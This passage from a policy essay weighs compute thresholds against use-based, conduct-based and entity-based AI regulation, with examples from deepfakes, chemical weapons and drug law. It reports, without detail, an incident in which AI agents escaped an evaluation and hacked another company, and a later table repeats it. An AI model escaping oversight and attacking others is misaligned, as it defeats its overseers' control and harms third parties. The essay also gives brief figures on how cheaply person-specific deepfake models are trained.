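That is less than 1/3,000 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Yet when Zyphra compared the model with closed commercial systems in four languages, the model scored highest for resemblance to the speaker on recordings made outside a studio. *ZipVoice* (2025) describes an even smaller voice-cloning model, with about 123 million parameters.

Image generators need more compute, though still well below the threshold. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) reports training a photorealistic image model in 314,000 chip-hours, for about $630,000. Each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total cannot be much above 314,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone can download the model, and a version of it runs on a good home computer.

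Epoch AI searched for every publicly disclosed model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and had found 33 by mid-2025. None was an image or audio generator, but three video generators probably belonged on the list.

| Model | What it makes | Training compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZONOS3-Mini | Cloned voices | About 2.7 × 10²¹ | 0.03 percent |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Images | Under 10²³ | Under 1 percent |
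| Z-Image | Images | At most about 1.1 × 10²⁴ | At most about 11 percent |
| Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | Video | Probably over 10²⁵ | Probably over 100 percent |

These figures show what small models can do, but not which model a particular scammer used, and investigators seldom establish that. There is better evidence of which models people choose for sexual images. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable models for generating pictures of specific people, most of them on a site called Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 such models built on Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular open image generators, and found that 96 percent depicted women. Some of the people depicted in the wider collection were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

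The makers of these models start with an open image generator and train a small add-on with pictures of one person. According to online tutorials, that can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would do about 9 × 10¹⁶ in that time, less than a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold. No workable compute threshold could cover the add-ons. A rule could instead cover the developer of the underlying generator, but Hawkins and colleagues say it is hard for developers of open models to prevent deepfakes completely, because this kind of further training works so well.

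Grok is the main exception. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is above both California's and Europe's thresholds. A separate model may have generated the pictures. Either way, SB 53 can cover the company without covering this harm, because it requires large developers to plan for catastrophes, and three million sexualized pictures don't meet its definition of one.

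Supporters of frontier thresholds therefore can't cite deepfake victims as people a threshold would have protected. This doesn't make thresholds a bad idea, because they are meant to prevent different harms.

### Whether frontier models hold more surprises

Deepfake tools only imitate people, so their misuses differ mainly in setting, and a diligent drafter could have listed most of them. A frontier model's misuses differ in kind, because it can write code, plan an experiment, persuade a customer and operate a computer.

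Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count "the full range of end-use applications" of a tool like ChatGPT, which someone might use in health care one day and space exploration the next. For some risks, especially the most extreme ones, he compared regulating such models use by use to a losing game of whac-a-mole. His testimony is on openparliament.ca.

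*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version of the argument. It identifies three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. It is hard to stop a released model from causing harm. And capabilities can spread quickly once someone publishes, steals or reproduces a model. The paper proposes safety standards, registration and reporting to help governments anticipate developments, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly including licences.

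The concern about unexpected capabilities looked fairly speculative in 2023. It looks less so after OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face in 2026. A list of prohibited uses depends on somebody choosing how to use a system, and an agent acting against its instructions doesn't fit that description.

But California's SB 53, a capability-based law, also did not cover the incident, even though its drafters had listed loss of control as a danger. When models are less predictable, any list, including a list of dangers, is more likely to miss something.

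The premise that frontier models have more unforeseen uses than deepfake tools is therefore probably true, though nobody has measured it. Researchers would have to compare the uses people predicted at a model's release with the harmful uses that appeared later, then do the same for a deepfake tool.

### Harms that an amendment would come too late to repair

The EU's ban on undressing systems took effect about eleven months after Grok filled X with sexualized pictures. The victims can't get their privacy back, and Sunday argued for acting earlier, saying "You shouldn't wait for a car crash to put up guardrails."

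Still, the amendment protects later victims. Legislatures have usually dealt with new technology this way, and it works fairly well when the harm is spread across many separate incidents, because the first cases cause an outcry and lawmakers respond before most of the damage has happened.

Rare catastrophes don't give this warning. Suppose that a model's help with biological weapons creates a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, enough to justify a serious rule. But the chance of two years passing without an attack is 0.999², or 99.8 percent, so a legislature that waits two years for evidence of harm will almost certainly see none. If an attack does happen, the amendment will come too late to prevent those deaths.

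The weak point is that the figures are invented. If the true chance is one in ten million, the expected toll is one death every hundred years, and a costly rule would be hard to defend. Testing hasn't settled the question either, since Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without confirming that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Someone who thinks such attacks are limited mainly by laboratory skill, or by the small number of people who want to commit them, can reasonably reject this premise.

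A middle position is also possible. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need a long time to build the capacity to govern powerful AI, so waiting until the uncertainty clears may leave too little time to prepare. This reasoning would make sense even to someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely. It supports hiring evaluators, collecting reports and developing tests now, but doesn't by itself support a power to block a model.

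The severity of a harm is a reason to act before it happens, whether a rule defines its scope by use or by capability. For instance, a government could screen orders for synthetic DNA without regulating any model. A model's capabilities matter only if the model is the best place to intervene.

### What broader definitions achieved in other fields

The weakest of the four claims is that capabilities are easier to define and measure than uses. Three laws show the results of replacing or supplementing a list with a definition based on purpose or effect.

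The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 treats *any* toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and has only the types and quantities that purpose requires. Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. The Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* explains that Schedule 1 is for chemicals with mainly military uses, while the other two cover chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses. The schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check, but they don't limit the ban.

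In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a novichok nerve agent that was on none of the Convention's schedules. The attack still violated the Convention because the general purpose criterion covered the agent. Member states added novichoks to the schedules in November 2019, the first update to the Convention, according to Courthouse News' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog*. Nine months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with what appears to have been a related agent outside the new entries. The general purpose criterion covered that agent too. It also covered the chlorine that Syrian government forces used as a weapon in 2014 and 2015, although chlorine is on no schedule and cities need it to treat water.

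Full coverage of novichoks did not bring the attackers to justice. UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, questions whether adding them to the treaty's list solved the underlying problems of compliance and accountability or "only temporarily masked" them. Most deepfake fraud has the same enforcement gap.

The criterion is a poor precedent for capability thresholds in one respect, because it works by looking at purpose. Chlorine is as toxic in a water plant as in a bomb, so a rule based on toxicity alone would have to ban both uses. The closest equivalent in deepfake law is Pennsylvania's forgery offence, which depends on the forger's intent.

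American drug law relies more on a substance's effects. Underground chemists used to change a banned drug's molecule slightly and sell the result legally until the government listed it. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, which treats a new substance intended for human consumption like a drug on the strictest schedule if its structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a listed drug.

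Sellers responded by printing "not for human consumption" on the packets. Prosecutors also have to prove similarity in each case, usually with expert witnesses on both sides. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado threw out charges over one drug because the experts disagreed so much about its structure that the law gave no fair warning. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a seller must also know either that the substance is illegal or which features make it an analogue.

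For fentanyl, the government eventually went back to something more like a list. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration banned a family of molecules defined by specific changes to fentanyl's structure, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. The Government Accountability Office found that law enforcement encounters with these variants fell by about 90 percent between 2016–17 and 2018–19. China's restrictions on the same family in 2019 probably contributed to the drop. But deaths kept rising because traffickers still had ordinary fentanyl to sell. A technical definition can therefore suppress what it covers without reducing the harm much.

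Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 comes closest to a pure capability-based rule. It covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", and forbids making or supplying one for that effect. The Act was meant to do away with lists, but its definition is so broad that Parliament had to list exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and food.

Courts and officials then disagreed about which substances the Act covered. The government accepted in 2016 that "poppers", a party drug, fell outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly. A court decision in 2018 suggested that indirect effects do count, which left the status of poppers in doubt. Some prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed in 2017 when judges treated the gas as an exempt medicine, but the Court of Appeal later rejected that view.

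The Home Office reviewed the Act in 2018 and found that shops had largely stopped selling these drugs openly. The share of adults in England and Wales who had used one in the previous year fell from 0.7 percent to 0.4 percent, although use had already been falling. Street dealers took over much of the trade, and use continued among homeless people and prisoners. The Act worked best against shops because they have fixed premises and a business to lose.

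Across these laws, open-ended definitions of a purpose or an effect covered new things that lists missed, but they gave officials more to prove and more to argue about. That supports adding a broad clause to a list. It doesn't show that capabilities are easier to define than uses, and the British law suggests that a rule based on capability alone covers too much.

AI is harder to test than a drug in at least one way, because a model gains abilities when someone connects it to new tools, while a seized powder stays the same. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that regulators who rely on capability tests would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that didn't exist when they certified the model. It argues for continuous evaluation in real use instead.

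This objection holds for any test that claims to certify a model as safe. It is weaker against a capability threshold for one danger, such as help with biological weapons, because testers need to examine only that danger. But such a threshold doesn't cover unforeseen harms, and covering them was the original reason for preferring capability thresholds.

### Which approach regulates more people

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends compute thresholds on different grounds. In a list of 95 theses on AI published in May 2024, he wrote that regulating by use or risk "often results in a far broader regulatory scope than technology-specific approaches", and gave the EU's AI Act as an example. He preferred, as a temporary measure, to use compute to identify a few leading labs for safety testing and disclosure.

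Dean Ball answered Hammond in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. Ball agreed that the EU's approach is too broad, but thought Hammond had left out a third option. A government can regulate models, specific uses of AI, or *conduct*. A law on conduct treats fraud the same way whatever technology the criminal used. Ball preferred to regulate conduct, which in practice means relying on general law and updating it where AI makes new crimes possible.

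Ball illustrated the difference with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had demonstrated that day. A researcher pointed a phone's camera at himself and asked the model to guess his mood. The EU's ban on emotion recognition could cover that request in a workplace or school. Ball observed that people may lawfully read one another's faces and asked why ChatGPT shouldn't. One answer is that software could monitor every face in a school all day, while a teacher glances at only a few. Still, the example shows how a ban written for surveillance products can also cover a casual question to a chatbot.

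Hammond replied that a conduct-based approach would be better than the EU's, but that it is still broader in scope than a compute threshold and serves a different purpose. General law punishes bad acts by anyone, while a compute threshold identifies a handful of companies for the government to watch. He also said he opposed regulating frontier models by statute and wanted only oversight under national security powers, so his theses don't support a law like SB 53 as readily as some readers might assume.

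He has a good case on the number of companies affected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover about 14 to 16 models in the coming years, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. By contrast, HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and much else.

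Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, read that bill, which never became law, as covering even a business that advertises a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, and they say the bill exempted small businesses as users of AI, but the point would hold for a larger employer.

The deepfake statutes don't fit Hammond's generalisation. Texas's election law applies only to people who make or distribute certain videos within 30 days of an election, and imposes no duties on anyone else. A use-based rule becomes broad when it requires paperwork for common activities like hiring, but one that forbids a specific abuse can be narrower than any compute threshold.

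### Regulating the developer

In their paper, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose entity-based rules, which regulate companies instead of models or uses. These rules apply based on facts about a company, such as how much it spends on AI research. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are developing frontier systems.

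Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the choice between regulating AI models and regulating their developers to the way American law treats drugs and banks. Regulators approve each drug separately because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A bank's product can become dangerous overnight if the bank manages its business badly, which is why much financial regulation applies to the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because developers modify models constantly and may use one model to build or monitor another.

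This has several practical advantages. A company can't escape the rule by training its next model with less compute, which matters now that most of Anthropic's 2026 models haven't exceeded California's compute threshold. Regulators don't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because the developer can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running. The rule can also cover dangers that aren't properties of any one model, such as a spy stealing an important algorithm, an employee sabotaging the company's monitoring, or dozens of small models working together on something that none could do alone.

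The paper's most useful argument is that if a law's duties begin when a developer discovers a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. An entity-based rule removes much of that incentive because it covers the company whatever the company finds, and the law can then make testing a duty. Capability thresholds can still determine which safeguards a model needs, but a developer that wants to avoid expensive safeguards would still have some reason to test less thoroughly, so outside testers would still be useful.

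Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already have ways to look through such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that the trick would be obvious in an industry this small. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well below the spending threshold. An entity-based rule for frontier developers would then cover too few companies. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else.

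Deepfakes are a mild version of that future. Voice cloning has already spread from specialist laboratories to free software on a phone, and an entity-based rule would do almost nothing about it. The paper doesn't claim that such a rule would, since it leaves identity fraud and child abuse images to laws that already forbid them. But a few years of similar progress in biology or hacking would be enough for a more serious capability to spread the same way.

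SB 53 already mixes the two approaches by combining a compute threshold with a revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such mixtures as a sensible intermediate step. A spending test would fit better than a revenue test, because a well-funded laboratory can build a frontier model before it earns much.

### What each layer would catch

A government could use each of these approaches for the harms it suits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) recommends that policymakers identify the harm as precisely as they can, and the actor best placed to prevent it. That actor may be a bank in the case of a scam, but it can only be the developer when an AI agent breaks out of a test. The table applies this idea to harms from the record and to some that worry supporters of frontier rules.

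| Harm | Rules most likely to catch it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice in a family-emergency scam | Fraud law; a duty on payment firms to reimburse victims | Callers abroad; cash and international payments |
| Forged confession before an election | Election deepfake law, then defamation | Labelled fakes in most states |
| Downloadable models of real women | Duties on hosting sites; intimate-image law once someone publishes a picture | Models and pictures that people keep private |
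| Sexualized pictures from a large company's chatbot | A duty to have reasonable safeguards; consumer protection law | Pictures outside the legal definition |
| Expert help with a biological weapon from a frontier model | Capability tests and safeguards required of large developers | Abilities that the tests don't reveal |
| AI agents that escape and hack another company | Security and incident-reporting duties on large developers | Damage done before anyone notices |
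| Weapon design with a small specialised model | Screening of DNA orders; perhaps a separate rule for biological models | Much of it, if the model is free to download |

Hosting sites deserve more attention than the deepfake statutes give them. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded all the models tagged as celebrities on Civitai, and that one user had uploaded 975 of them. A site that enforced a consent rule against its most active uploaders could remove a large share of the supply. The rest would probably move to private groups, where fewer people would come across it.

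Layers add protection only if they fail for different reasons. If fraud prosecutions, duties on advertising platforms and checks by banks each stopped half of all deepfake scams, and failed independently, only 12.5 percent (0.5³) of the scams would get past all three. If the same overseas ring could defeat all three in the same way, the share would be closer to 50 percent. A bank's check on an unusual transfer is valuable partly because it works even when nobody knows who the caller is.

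Each layer also costs money, often for companies that don't profit from the technology. A reimbursement duty would make banks pay for scams that began with an advertisement on a social network. Lawmakers could split the cost among the bank, the platform and the maker of the voice-cloning tool, but the tool may be a free download whose developer earns nothing from the scam and can't tell that it happened.
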